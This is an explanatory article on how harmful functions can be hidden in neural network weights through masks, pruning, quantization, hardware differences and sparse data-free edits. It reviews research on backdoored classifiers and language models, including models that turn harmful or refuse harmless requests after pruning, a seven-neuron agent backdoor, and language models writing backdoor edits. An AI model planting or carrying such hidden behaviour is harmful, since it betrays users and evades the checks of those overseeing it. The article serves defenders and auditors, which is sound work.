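# Harmful functions hidden in neural network weights by masks or sparse edits

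## What it means to hide a function in a network's weights

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than on rules written by a programmer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. People generally can't tell from looking at the weights what the network will do with a given input. Trained networks are shared as checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, and most people who run a checkpoint did not help train it.

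Someone can store a second function among a network's weights, one that works against the person running the model and that ordinary tests miss. In published experiments, such functions have made an image classifier misread stop signs, made a language model answer dangerous requests, and put a brand name into a chatbot's replies.

### Neurons, weights and masks

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. One common function leaves positive sums as they are and turns negative sums into zero. Neurons side by side form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced backdoors in image classifiers, write a whole layer as

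a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

where a_i is the list of outputs of layer i, w_i its table of weights, b_i its biases and φ the non-linear function. The last layer of an image classifier gives a probability for each class. In a language model it gives a probability for each possible next piece of text.

A neuron with three inputs, no bias, and the weights 2, 1 and −3 outputs 2 + 1 − 3 = 0 when every input is 1. Setting the third weight to zero changes the output to 3. The first two weights could already produce that 3, and the edit only removed the weight that was cancelling it.

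A mask is a list of ones and zeros, one for each weight, where a one keeps the weight and a zero removes it. The mask in the example is (1, 1, 0). With the mask (0, 1, 1), the sum would be −2 and the output would stay at 0, so the result depends on which weight is removed. Pruning means setting weights or whole neurons to zero, usually to make a model smaller or faster. A sparse edit changes a very small share of a model's weights, and the new values can be anything. For example, changing the third weight from −3 to −1 gives an output of 2. That edit changes a third of the weights in this toy neuron, but a large language model has billions of weights.

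An input can have the same effect as a mask. If all three weights stay unchanged and the third input is set to 0, the output is again 3. A backdoor works on this principle. It is a planted behaviour that appears only under a condition the planter chose. The input pattern that sets it off is called the trigger, and in this example it is a zero in third place.

### Room to spare

Pruning research suggests that networks usually don't need all their weights for their ordinary work, which could leave room for a second function that doesn't damage the first. Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh's *SparseGPT* (2023) removed half the weights of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion of them, in a single pass. The usual measure of the effect is perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. A perplexity of 6 means, roughly, that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among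 six equally likely continuations. *A Survey on Model Compression for Large Language Models* (2023) lists the change for OPT-175B as −0.14, a slight improvement, though *SparseGPT* found no such gain on other texts and attributes it to the dataset. The choice of which weights to remove matters a good deal. On the much smaller OPT-2.7B, removing the half closest to zero gave a perplexity of 63.43, while the SparseGPT method gave 15.78.

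Later models tend to lose more performance when pruned. Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, pruned Llama-2-7B, which has about 6.5 billion prunable weights, and retrained a small number of the remaining weights along the way. Perplexity rose from 5.47 to 6.66 with half the weights gone, and to 20.98 with 90% gone. In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025), pruning half the weights without retraining raised perplexity from 4.57 to 5.54 in Llama-2-13B, and from 5.83 to 8.96 in the newer and smaller Llama-3-8B. Larger models lose less. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), whose method removes whole components instead of single weights, reports that 50% pruning reduced average accuracy on standard tasks from 72.1% to 66.5% in Qwen3-32B and from 65.4% to 47.6% in Qwen3-4B.

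The measured loss from pruning also depends on which abilities are tested. Many pruning methods use a small sample of text to decide which weights are important. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) varied that sample in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*. Depending on the sample, Llama-3.1-8B kept between 62% and 79% of its original ability at 50% pruning, averaged over general knowledge, common sense, code and mathematics. At 60% pruning, four choices of sample differed by less than three points on common sense, but the share of coding ability kept ranged from 0.4% to 52.3%.

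In *Half the Experts, All the Code*, Jha (2026) found a similar split in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model is made up largely of "experts", separate sub-networks of which only a few act on any one piece of text. With half the experts deleted, the model solved 89.6% of the problems in the main coding benchmark, up from 89.0%. Its score on a second coding benchmark fell from 77.2% to 72.8%, and its perplexity on general conversation more than doubled.

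These studies show that billions of weights can change with a few benchmark scores barely changing, and recipients often check only a few such scores. None of the studies tested whether a harmful function would fit in the spare capacity.

### Three senses of "hidden"

A function can be stored in the weights and stay inactive until someone alters them. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) modified five open language models so that they behaved normally as downloaded and harmfully once the user pruned them. They tested the three pruning methods available in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. One modified copy of Qwen2.5-7B complied with 9.3% of harmful requests before pruning, close to the 7.7% of the untouched original. After pruning removed 20% of its weights, it complied with 95.7%. Another copy put a brand name into 0.1% of its answers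 before pruning and into 99.5% afterwards. In Llama-3.1-8B, the brand name reached 98.8% of answers under one pruning method but only 4.7% under another. Before pruning, the modifications changed average benchmark scores by less than three points in the three models that the paper covers most fully. The modified Llama also complied with fewer harmful requests than the original before pruning, so a careful user might even prefer it.

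In these experiments, the user unknowingly activates the behaviour by altering the network. Someone can also alter the network deliberately, using a particular mask as the key to a second network inside the first.

An ordinary backdoor is already active when the model is downloaded, and it needs only a trigger in the input, with no further change to the weights. Gu and colleagues built a traffic-sign detector that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they carried a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. It misclassified 90.3% of the marked stop signs this way, while its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the detector labelled the photograph a speed limit with 95% confidence. Triggers in text can be just as small. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor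 Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, gives the example of the letters "tq", which make a backdoored model classify a sentence as negative wherever they appear.

"Hidden" can also be a mathematical claim. For some constructions there is a proof, under cryptographic assumptions, that no computationally feasible test can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. Such a proof covers even tests that nobody has thought of yet, whereas a dormant or triggered function is hidden only from the tests that somebody happened to run.

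A single model can combine a dormant function with a trigger. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) describes models that pass a backdoor check at full size and respond to a trigger only after compression. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) covers compression by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reports backdoors that almost never work at the full 32 bits per weight but succeed far more often at 8 bits. With pruning, most of the network designs it tested had to lose 10% of their weights before the backdoor worked reliably. Testing the downloaded file therefore doesn't cover the compressed copy, and a recipient who plans to run that copy needs to test it too.

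### From poisoned data to edited weights

The work on traffic signs began with poisoned training data. Gu and colleagues added mislabelled images carrying the trigger to the training set. In a simpler experiment with handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel in a corner, and error on ordinary digits never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points. The backdoor could also survive retraining. After the American sign detector had been retrained on Swedish signs, it classified 74.9% of ordinary ones correctly but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. The paper noted that a dishonest trainer might instead set the weights by hand, but did not test this. A second paper, *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, soon planted backdoors in finished models without their original training data. By January 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026),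 the final report of a US intelligence community research programme, listed tampering with weights as a separate category from poisoning data and tampering with the network's design. A data-free backdoor is planted by changing weights directly, without the model's training data. More people could plant this kind of backdoor, since anyone who can open and save a checkpoint can try.

### Who could tamper, and what the recipient sees

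The original developer has the most power to hide a function, because it controls the data, the training and the final file. An insider at an honest developer may have nearly as much. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, sabotaged the training of models there. People who take a published model, train it further for a special purpose or compress it, and upload the result under their own name can also hide a function in it. An attacker can also upload a tampered model under a name one typing error away from the real one, which researchers have shown could plausibly fool careless users.

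The recipient usually has white-box access, meaning they can read all the weights as well as send the model questions. But the weights contain almost no information about the model's past, and only the developer knows the training data, the order of the training steps and the intentions behind them. Gu and colleagues (2017) considered a customer who supplies a dataset and a network design, receives weights back, and accepts them if accuracy on some held-back examples is high enough. Someone who downloads a language model today has not even seen the dataset. They may instead have a reference model, a trusted copy or close relative to compare with the suspect checkpoint, provided that the uploader named the source truthfully.

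Reese and colleagues knew of no hidden triggers in use outside research, and their programme's detectors found no coordinated attack among the public models they examined. The detectors' result is weak reassurance, because the same programme found that statistical analysis of weights is much less effective on large models. Criminals have uploaded model files containing ordinary malicious code, but that is a separate problem that does not involve the weights.

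### Counting successes and false alarms

Suppose a tester who knows the trigger runs a backdoored classifier on 1,000 ordinary inputs and 200 triggered ones. It classifies 940 of the ordinary inputs correctly, so its clean accuracy is 94%. It gives the planted answer on 190 of the triggered inputs, so the attack success rate is 95%. A model of the same design without the backdoor classifies 945 ordinary inputs correctly and gives the planted answer on 4 of the triggered ones through ordinary error. A recipient who does not know the trigger can measure only the clean accuracy, which is half a percentage point below the expected 94.5%.

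Attack success rates need to be compared with those of an unmodified model, because the modification sometimes accounts for only part of the harmful behavior. Under one of the pruning settings that Egashira and colleagues tried, the modified Llama-3.1-8B complied with 63.7% of harmful requests. The unmodified model, pruned in the same way, complied with 29.3%, so a fair part of the harmful compliance came from pruning alone.

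A detector's false-positive rate, the share of clean models that it wrongly flags, matters because even a rate of 5% can mean that most of the flagged models are clean. Suppose a company screens 1,010 checkpoints, 10 of which carry a backdoor. At that rate, a detector that catches 9 of the 10 also flags 50 of the 1,000 clean checkpoints. Only 9 of the 59 flagged checkpoints, about 15%, have a backdoor.

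False alarms of this kind troubled Reese and colleagues throughout their programme, because a network that consistently gets one class wrong may have a backdoor or just be badly trained. Networks also learn shortcuts on their own, such as linking cows with grass because the training photographs showed them together, and an attacker can exploit a shortcut much like a planted trigger. A detector that flags such a network has found a real weakness, but not evidence that anyone tampered with the weights.

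## What a mask can bring out of a network

Removing one weight from a neuron can change its output, and a mask can remove any combination of a network's weights. A network with a million weights has 2^1,000,000 possible masks, and each leaves a different, smaller network, called a subnetwork. Starting in 2019, several research groups found subnetworks that could classify images or translate sentences although nobody had trained their weights. By the same reasoning, a large enough random network contains harmful functions that nobody put there. How much this should worry a recipient depends on how much information someone must add to extract such a function.

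### Working networks among random weights

An untrained network's weights are random, so on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, it picks the right one of the ten digits about 10% of the time. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) applied masks to untrained networks and left every remaining weight at its random starting value. To choose the first masks, they trained a network, found which weights ended up largest, and kept only those weights in the untrained version. Accuracy rose to nearly 40%. It reached 80% when they favoured large weights that had also kept their sign during training.

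The training algorithm then adjusted the mask while the weights stayed fixed. The masked networks scored 95.3% on the digits and 65.4% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Scaling up the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones raised the scores to 97.8% and 76.3%. Ordinary training of the same networks gave 97.7% and 78.3%.

Zhou and colleagues explain this by treating masking as a kind of training. Training moves each weight up or down, while a mask can move a weight only to zero. Their early masks mostly removed weights that training had been pushing towards zero. In a separate test, networks generally learned better with the removed weights held at zero than with them frozen at their random starting values, which fits the explanation.

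Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, got similar results on ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs. They gave each weight a score, kept the weights with the highest scores, and let the training algorithm adjust the scores instead of the weights. In a network with 69 million random weights, a mask that kept 30% of them reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as ResNet-34, a trained network with about as many weights as the mask kept. Ordinary training of all 69 million weights does better, reaching 78.1%.

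Accuracy also depended on how the random weights were chosen. The 73.3% came from a network in which all the weights in a layer had the same size and only their signs were random. With weights drawn from a normal distribution, accuracy was 68.0%. On CIFAR-10, the best masks kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. A mask that keeps nearly all the weights leaves the random network almost unchanged. Ramanujan and colleagues point out that the number of possible masks is largest when about half the weights are kept, which gives the search the most masks to choose from.

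The effect extends beyond images to machine translation. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) built a transformer, the design behind current language models, by reusing one layer's random weights in every layer and changing only the mask. With pretrained word representations added, the masked networks reached 98% and 92% of the scores of trained transformers on two translation tests.

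### A theorem about width

These experiments left open whether good subnetworks are a general fact about large random networks. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proved that they are, under certain conditions. (Researchers call a subnetwork that works without training a "strong lottery ticket".) The theorem starts with any target network F that has l layers, and a random network G that has 2l layers and weights drawn evenly from between −1 and 1. If G is wide enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ there is a mask that turns G into a network G̃ for which

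|G̃(x) − F(x)| ≤ ε for every input x of length at most 1.

Here ε is the accepted error and δ is the accepted chance of failure. Both networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. No layer of the target may increase the norm of its input, and no weight in the target may exceed 1/√m in absolute value, where m is the number of inputs to its layer. The mask keeps as many weights as the target has, up to a constant factor.

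"Wide enough" was a demanding condition at first. For a target with d neurons in each layer, Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, put the width that Malach's proof requires at about d⁵l²/ε². They reduced it to a constant times

d · log(dl / min(ε, δ)).

For a target with ten layers of 1,000 neurons, and with ε and δ both at 0.01, the older condition requires a width of about 10²¹, leaving out constant factors, while the newer one requires about 14,000. Pensia and colleagues also proved that, for networks with two layers, no method can do much better.

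The improvement comes from adding random numbers together. Suppose the target has a weight of 0.37, and the random network has the numbers 0.82, −0.55, 0.11, −0.31 and 0.64 available. The nearest single number, 0.11, is off by 0.26. But 0.82 − 0.55 + 0.11 = 0.38, which is off by only 0.01, and a mask can produce this sum by removing the other two numbers. Five numbers have 32 subsets and twenty have more than a million, so the error shrinks quickly as more numbers become available. Pensia and colleagues allowed about 21 random numbers for each of the 397,000 weights in a trained digit classifier. The rebuilt network had the same 97.19% accuracy as the original, though finding the sums took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores.

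*On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Natale, Ferré and Giambartolomei, 2024) gave the first guarantee on the size of the subnetwork, which proofs based on sums had not limited. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) extended the theorem to attention, the part of a transformer that relates each piece of text to the others. For inputs of size d and H parallel attention units, the internal width must be of the order of d · log(H·d^(3/2)). The paper's result for whole transformers omits normalization layers, which nearly all current language models have. More importantly for a recipient, all these theorems are about random weights. Training makes the weights depend on one another, so none of the theorems applies directly to a finished checkpoint.

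The theorem of Pensia and colleagues implies that, with high probability, a single random network contains an approximation of every target network of the given size. These include both a traffic-sign reader and a sabotaged version of it, so the existence of a mask that produces bad behaviour is not by itself evidence of tampering.

Malach and colleagues showed that no efficient algorithm can be guaranteed to find the best mask for every task, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard. They also showed that removing whole neurons is much weaker than removing single weights. In a random two-layer network, removing neurons can't efficiently reproduce even one ordinary neuron. The experiments on images still found good masks with ordinary training methods, though not provably the best ones. *Double-Scoring* (2026) treats the existence of these subnetworks as settled and reports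 a way to find them reliably with about as much compute as standard training.

### Where the function resides

If a mask turns random numbers into a digit classifier, it is fair to ask whether the classifier was in the network or in the mask. Counting the possible masks helps. There are N!/(K!(N−K)!) ways to keep K weights out of N. Picking out one of them takes about

N · [−p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)] bits,

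where p = K/N is the share of weights kept. For a million weights and p = ½, the expression in brackets is 1, so the mask can carry about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. A mask that keeps only 1% of a million weights can carry about 81,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes. The ImageNet mask of Ramanujan and colleagues could carry about 61 million bits, or 7.6 megabytes. These figures are upper limits, since a task may need less.

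The random weights can't have supplied any knowledge of the task, because a random-number generator can produce all of them from one short number, the seed, before anyone has chosen a task. Zhou and colleagues noted that the seed and the mask are enough to store the whole network. In the translation experiment, every layer used the same random numbers, so the layers differed only in their masks.

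Pensia and colleagues used a similar count to prove their lower limit on width. A network with N weights has at most 2^N masks, and each mask selects one function. Two functions that differ by more than the accepted error need different masks, so a network with too few weights doesn't have enough masks to cover all the targets.

A mask works only with the particular weights it was made for and would be useless on another random network. But the person who makes the mask chooses the function it brings out, much as someone could cut a stencil for a page of random letters so that the visible ones spell a message.

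A mask file of several kilobytes or more from an outside source therefore deserves as much suspicion as a model, because it may contain most of a harmful function even if nothing harmful was hidden in the checkpoint it belongs to. When a very short instruction brings out a complex function, however, the function must already have been in the weights.

### A second network behind a short key

Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, built networks of this kind. They trained a single ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million weights, on several tasks at once. The network performs a public task when its weights are in their stored order, and a secret task when a secret key is used to reorder the weights in each layer. The key isn't a mask, because it removes no weights, but the same count applies. It is only a few hundred bits long, which is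 far too short to describe an image classifier, so the second classifier was already in the weights, where joint training had put it.

The tasks were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), photographed house numbers and German traffic signs. With two tasks in one network, no task lost more than 0.45 percentage points of accuracy compared with a network trained for it alone. The losses stayed small with all four tasks. But these networks stored an extra set of numbers for every task, which an inspector could notice and count. Guo and colleagues also trained versions without these extra numbers, which lost more accuracy on the four tasks.

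| Task | Alone | All four together | Alone, no extra numbers | All four, no extra numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.45% | 93.83% | 93.35% | 90.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.14% | 74.89% | 68.22% | 65.81% |
| House numbers | 97.94% | 97.73% | 97.87% | 96.75% |
| Traffic signs | 97.61% | 97.52% | 97.83% | 97.11% |

Guo and colleagues also trained one ResNet-50 under ten different keys, all for the same task. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 points on CIFAR-100. The smaller ResNet-18 lost more accuracy, which suggests that larger networks can hold more hidden networks.

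Their scenario was industrial espionage, in which an employee smuggles a company's private model out inside a harmless public one and an accomplice with the key recovers it. Someone who downloads the public model and runs it as stored gets a network that performs only the public task. The hidden network can run only if a program reorders the weights, so a recipient should also read any loading software that comes with a checkpoint.

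A key can also consist of changes to a few weights. In *Dormant Neural Trojans* (Fu, Kiourti and Li, 2022), a traffic-sign classifier, as delivered, gave the planted answer for 0.79% of images containing the trigger. Changing five weights raised this to 99.93%.

### What the hardness proof covers

Guo and colleagues claim that detecting their hidden networks is computationally infeasible. They consider an inspector who knows the method and the secret task, has labelled examples of that task, and lacks only the key. The inspector must determine whether any reordering of the weights would bring the error on those examples below a chosen limit. Guo and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete, so a fast method that solved it in every case would also solve a large family of other hard problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

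The proof is about answering the question in every case, which limits how much it protects a hidden network. It translates logic puzzles into very simple linear models whose weights are all 1 or −1. This shows that some instances of the question are hard, but not that it is hard for a ResNet-50 trained on photographs. Finding masks is also hard in the worst case, yet ordinary training methods still find good ones.

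Even if an inspector could answer the NP-complete question instantly, it would be a poor test for tampering, because it would also flag honest networks. In the same paper, Guo and colleagues took honest networks, each trained on one public task, and looked for a reordering that would perform a different task. They found one every time. Three networks reordered for CIFAR-10 reached between 89.5% and 91.5% accuracy, and three reordered for house numbers reached between 93.0% and 95.4%.

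A stricter error limit doesn't solve this. Networks with one hidden task scored at least 92.5% on CIFAR-10, only a point above the best network with no hidden task. The network with all four hidden tasks scored 90.0%, below two of the three networks with none.

Reordering a network's weights can make it appear to contain a hidden function when it doesn't, because a free choice of order carries a great deal of information. One layer of ResNet-50 with 36,864 weights has about 10^152,336 possible orders, and specifying one takes roughly 63 kilobytes. Guo and colleagues found their orders by matching the weights of a network with no hidden function to those of a network already trained for the other task. The order therefore supplied the function from outside the network, much as a mask does with random weights.

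In a planted network, however, a short key is enough to find the right order. An inspector would have to search through the possible keys, and a key of 256 random bits has 2^256 possible values, far too many to try. This protection comes from the key's length and randomness and has little to do with the NP-completeness proof. It disappears if the key is easy to guess. Guo and colleagues suggest that even a password someone can memorise might serve as the key, but an inspector who knows the method could try a list of common passwords.

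### Switches that the user operates

These schemes require someone who knows a secret to act after the model is delivered. But *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) showed that pruning a carefully chosen set of weights can weaken the effects of safety training even in a model that nobody has tampered with.

Egashira and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant behaviour in a model that appears when a user compresses the model by pruning it. They tested five models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo, Gemma and Mistral families. Besides the harmful answers and inserted brand names already described, which reached 95.7% and 99.5%, they planted needless refusals. OLMo-2-7B refused 2.1% of harmless requests before pruning and up to 98.7% afterwards. A copy without the planted behaviour refused 4.6% after the same pruning.

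In this case, the downloaded weights rather than the mask supplied the harmful function. Although a pruning mask for a model of this size has billions of entries, the pruning program calculates them from the weights themselves, a public rule and a sample of ordinary text. The user chooses only the pruning method and the share of weights to remove. The attacker did not need to know these choices in advance, and the same pruning had far less effect on untouched models.

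The harmful behavior did not appear under every setting. With one form of pruning, the modified Llama-3.1-8B complied with 19.3% of harmful requests, compared with 18.7% for the unmodified model. A recipient who tested only that form would have seen almost nothing unusual.

Egashira and colleagues tried several safeguards against the harmful answers and found none reliable. In one, they replaced the text sample that guides the pruning with dangerous requests followed by refusals. With the SparseGPT pruning method, harmful compliance in three models fell from 36.0–89.3% to 0.1–3.7%, but scores on standard benchmarks also dropped by three to four points. With Wanda, another pruning method, compliance stayed above 86%.

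Restoring the small group of weights that had suppressed the behaviour reduced compliance to 14% or less when the original model was used to identify them. This method is much less reliable without a trusted original, because a user who has only the tampered copy must guess which weights to restore. With the guessed weights restored, compliance ranged from 3.3% to 75.3%.

Retraining the pruned model helped when the training data targeted the specific harm. General instruction data improved Qwen2.5-7B's other scores but did not remove its harmful compliance. When half of the data consisted of refusals to dangerous requests, compliance fell almost to zero after five training steps. But a user has to know what kind of harm to train against, and refusal examples would not suit a model that refuses too much. Quantizing the pruned model did not remove the behaviour, and attack success stayed between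 85% and 128% of its previous level.

Other routine steps can also activate planted behaviour. Egashira and colleagues cite earlier studies, two of them by members of the same group, which found that quantization alone can do this in a language model that seems harmless at full precision. Another study they cite found the same for fine-tuning, in which the user trains the downloaded model a little further for their own purposes.

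The choice of hardware can also trigger hidden behaviour. Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order in which a chip adds up numbers affects the last digits. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a calculation whose exact answer is 1. One Nvidia chip, the A100, returned 0.99999994 and a newer one, the H100, returned 0.99999905. Such differences are normally harmless. Möller and colleagues altered three kinds of image classifier so that a chosen picture received one label on one chip and a different label on another. This worked in at least 94% of attempts on average, except between two set-ups whose arithmetic was identical for one of the classifiers. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. The attack applies only to particular pictures chosen in advance, and it became ineffective with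 more than four of them in one model.

In *Weight2Shell* (2026), the security company CertiK loaded identical language model weight files on a Mac and on a remote A100, and confirmed the match with digital fingerprints of the files. It then typed the same greeting into a coding assistant that had permission to run commands. The assistant opened the calculator program when the model ran on the Mac, but only replied politely when the model ran on the A100. This is one demonstration by a company that sells security services, but it shows that matching files don't guarantee matching behaviour.

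### Testing every form that will run

A recipient should therefore begin by listing every form in which the model will run, including the file as downloaded, each pruned or quantized copy, each version with further training, and each type of chip and supporting software. Combinations need their own entries, because a company might test a full-size model in its data centre and then put a smaller copy on staff laptops, where both the weights and the chips are different. Each pruning entry should record the method and the share of weights removed, since a model can behave well under one setting and badly under another.

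The recipient should then repeat the same safety tests on every entry. The tests should include ordinary questions as well as dangerous requests, because a model that inserts advertising or refuses harmless questions could pass a test made up only of dangerous requests. If the model can use tools, the tests should also check for unexpected commands. Running a trusted, related model through the same steps shows how much of any change comes from compression alone.

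Repeated tests can still miss a behaviour that needs an unknown trigger, or one tied to a single picture that the tester doesn't have. They catch behaviour that compression alone brings out if they check for it. A new chip, a new compression setting or another round of training creates another version, and the tests should run again on that version before it goes into use.

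## What small edits and data-free changes have planted

Retesting does little to expose a backdoor that works in every version of a model and activates only on an unknown trigger. Since 2021, researchers have planted such backdoors by editing the weights of trained models, often using a few dozen examples and sometimes none. Checkpoint auditors need to know how small these edits can be and what they have made models do.

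### From image classifiers to language models

Most early backdoor research relied on training on poisoned data. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, instead set weights directly, using a single laptop and between 50 and 250 sample images. They planted backdoors in classifiers for handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs and faces. Images with the trigger received the planted label at least 96% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most three percentage points. On the small photographs, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with 50 images, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 for a similar result.

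These networks were small, and the digit classifier had only about 25,000 weights. The 96% also excludes triggers that didn't suit a network and cases where both direct editing and poisoning failed. For the photographs and faces, Hong and colleagues had to adapt the trigger to the network, so someone planting a harmful function may not always be free to choose the trigger.

In *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks*, Lv, Yue and colleagues (2023) planted a backdoor by retraining the model on unrelated substitute data. The method was data-free only in that it didn't need the original training set. They reported a success rate of nearly 100% and a loss of performance on the main task that they called "acceptable".

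*Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) planted a backdoor without using any images, even substitute ones, and without retraining. The attack changed one neuron in each layer before the last, plus some weights in the last layer. Every classifier tested, on every dataset, gave the planted label to 100% of inputs containing the trigger, and accuracy on clean inputs fell by less than three percentage points. The tests again covered only classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels, with a fixed patch of pixels as the trigger.

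Similar work followed on language models. In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin described altering GPT-J-6B, an open model with about 6 billion weights, in *PoisonGPT*, a blog post for the company Mithril Security. The altered model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but still answered another question correctly. Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a toxic-language benchmark, differed from the original's by 0.1%. This was more a demonstration than an experiment, since Huynh and Hardouin tested one false fact and one benchmark and did not measure how often the false answer appeared. Their company was also promoting a product for tracing where models come from. The edit had no separate trigger, so any tester who asked about the moon landing would have found it.

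In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) edited GPT-J and the smaller GPT-2-XL to respond to a trigger, the letters "tq". They used 15 examples for each task, and editing took two minutes for one model and about six for the other. Depending on the task, the trigger made the models label sentences as negative, file news stories under sport, give "Hungarian" as a person's mother tongue, or write unfavourable opinions about whatever topic came up. Immediately after editing, the trigger worked 96.4% to 100% of the time. Scores on ordinary inputs fell by no more than about 0.6 points.

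The backdoor also survived ordinary further training. After Li and colleagues trained the edited models on a task's full clean dataset, the trigger still worked at least 99.9% of the time in GPT-2-XL and 85% to 89% of the time in GPT-J.

Both models were old by 2024, and GPT-2-XL was poor at some of the tasks. Without worked examples in the prompt, the unedited model classified the tone of only 57.8% of sentences correctly, when guessing gets about half, so it had little accuracy to lose. The result with worked examples is more convincing evidence that the edit preserved accuracy, which was 86.1% both before and after.

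### Two results from November 2026

Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) later made a much smaller edit to an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands. In *Lazare, veni foras*, they changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of a model with 8 billion weights, and the planted action appeared in at least 98.8% of triggered cases. The rate was lower on a model with 27 billion weights, at 51.0% with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393.

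These rates come from recorded sessions. The test supplied the earlier text at each step and checked whether the model predicted the planted command. In the main experiments, that command only printed a harmless marker. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that tests with agents acting freely are still needed to show whether the findings extend to complete attacks. The command never appeared in sessions without the trigger. One of these tests covered 2,169 sessions, and finding none in that many is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.14%. AI systems that examined the weights could often spot the edits.

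*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. An attacker would need permission to change the stored weights, which they could get through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. Models that a company trains itself could therefore be altered, as well as those it downloads.

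In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) asked five general-purpose language models to make such edits from a written instruction, with no task data and without running the target model. All five planted a backdoor in a small digit classifier, but only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three targets.

The largest target had about half a billion weights and only sorted news articles into four categories. Each target had one fixed trigger in a fixed place. Wang and colleagues don't have complete records of every attempt, so their results show that a general-purpose model can do this, but not how often a request would succeed. The result still matters for judging who could tamper with a model, because direct editing used to require a specialist and AI has reduced that need. The central idea behind the Microsoft edit also came from an AI coding agent, in February 2026.

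### How small the edits were

The losses in the table are in percentage points. The figures for Wang and colleagues refer to the edits that GPT-6 Astra made.

| Work | Type of model | Share of weights changed | Data needed | Attack success rate | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, 2021 | Small image classifiers | 3–10% of neurons in each fully connected layer | 50–250 images | 96–100% | Up to 3 |
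| Huynh and Hardouin, 2023 | GPT-J-6B | Not given | One false statement | Not measured | 0.1 difference on one benchmark |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-2-XL | About 2% | 15 examples | 96.4–100% | Up to 0.6 |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-J | About 3% | 15 examples | 96.9–100% | Up to 0.6 |
| Cao and colleagues, 2024 | Image classifiers | One neuron per layer, plus some output weights | None | 100% | Under 3 |
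| Zeng and colleagues, 2026 | Agent model, 8 billion weights | About 0.001% (7 neurons) | 23 examples | At least 98.8% | No benchmark comparison |
| Zeng and colleagues, 2026 | Language model, 27 billion weights | Under 0.001% (6 neurons) | 23 or 2,393 examples | 51.0% or 83.7% | 0–4.5 on three tests |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Digit classifier | Under 0.01% (6 weights) | None | 100% | None measured |
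| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Photograph classifier (ResNet-18) | 0.75% | None | 100% | 1.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen2.5-0.5B, sorting news | 0.02–0.11% | None | 100% | From 0.3 lost to 0.7 gained |

The shares for Zeng and colleagues are estimates. In an 8-billion-weight model, each edited neuron has three lists of roughly 4,000 weights, so seven neurons hold about 85,000 weights.

The success rates aren't directly comparable between rows, because a classifier with ten labels only has to pick the planted one, while the agent has to produce every piece of a command in the right order. But chance explains very little of any of these rates. Before editing, the three kinds of target that Wang and colleagues used gave the planted answer on 0.6% to 1.6% of triggered inputs.

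Poisoned training changes far more of a network's weights than a direct edit that achieves the same result. When Wang and colleagues trained the news classifier on poisoned data, the trigger worked every time, and 99.84% of the weights changed. The direct edit was just as reliable but changed only 0.02%, about one weight for every 4,000 that training changed. On the digit classifier, poisoning changed 214,748 weights and the edit changed six.

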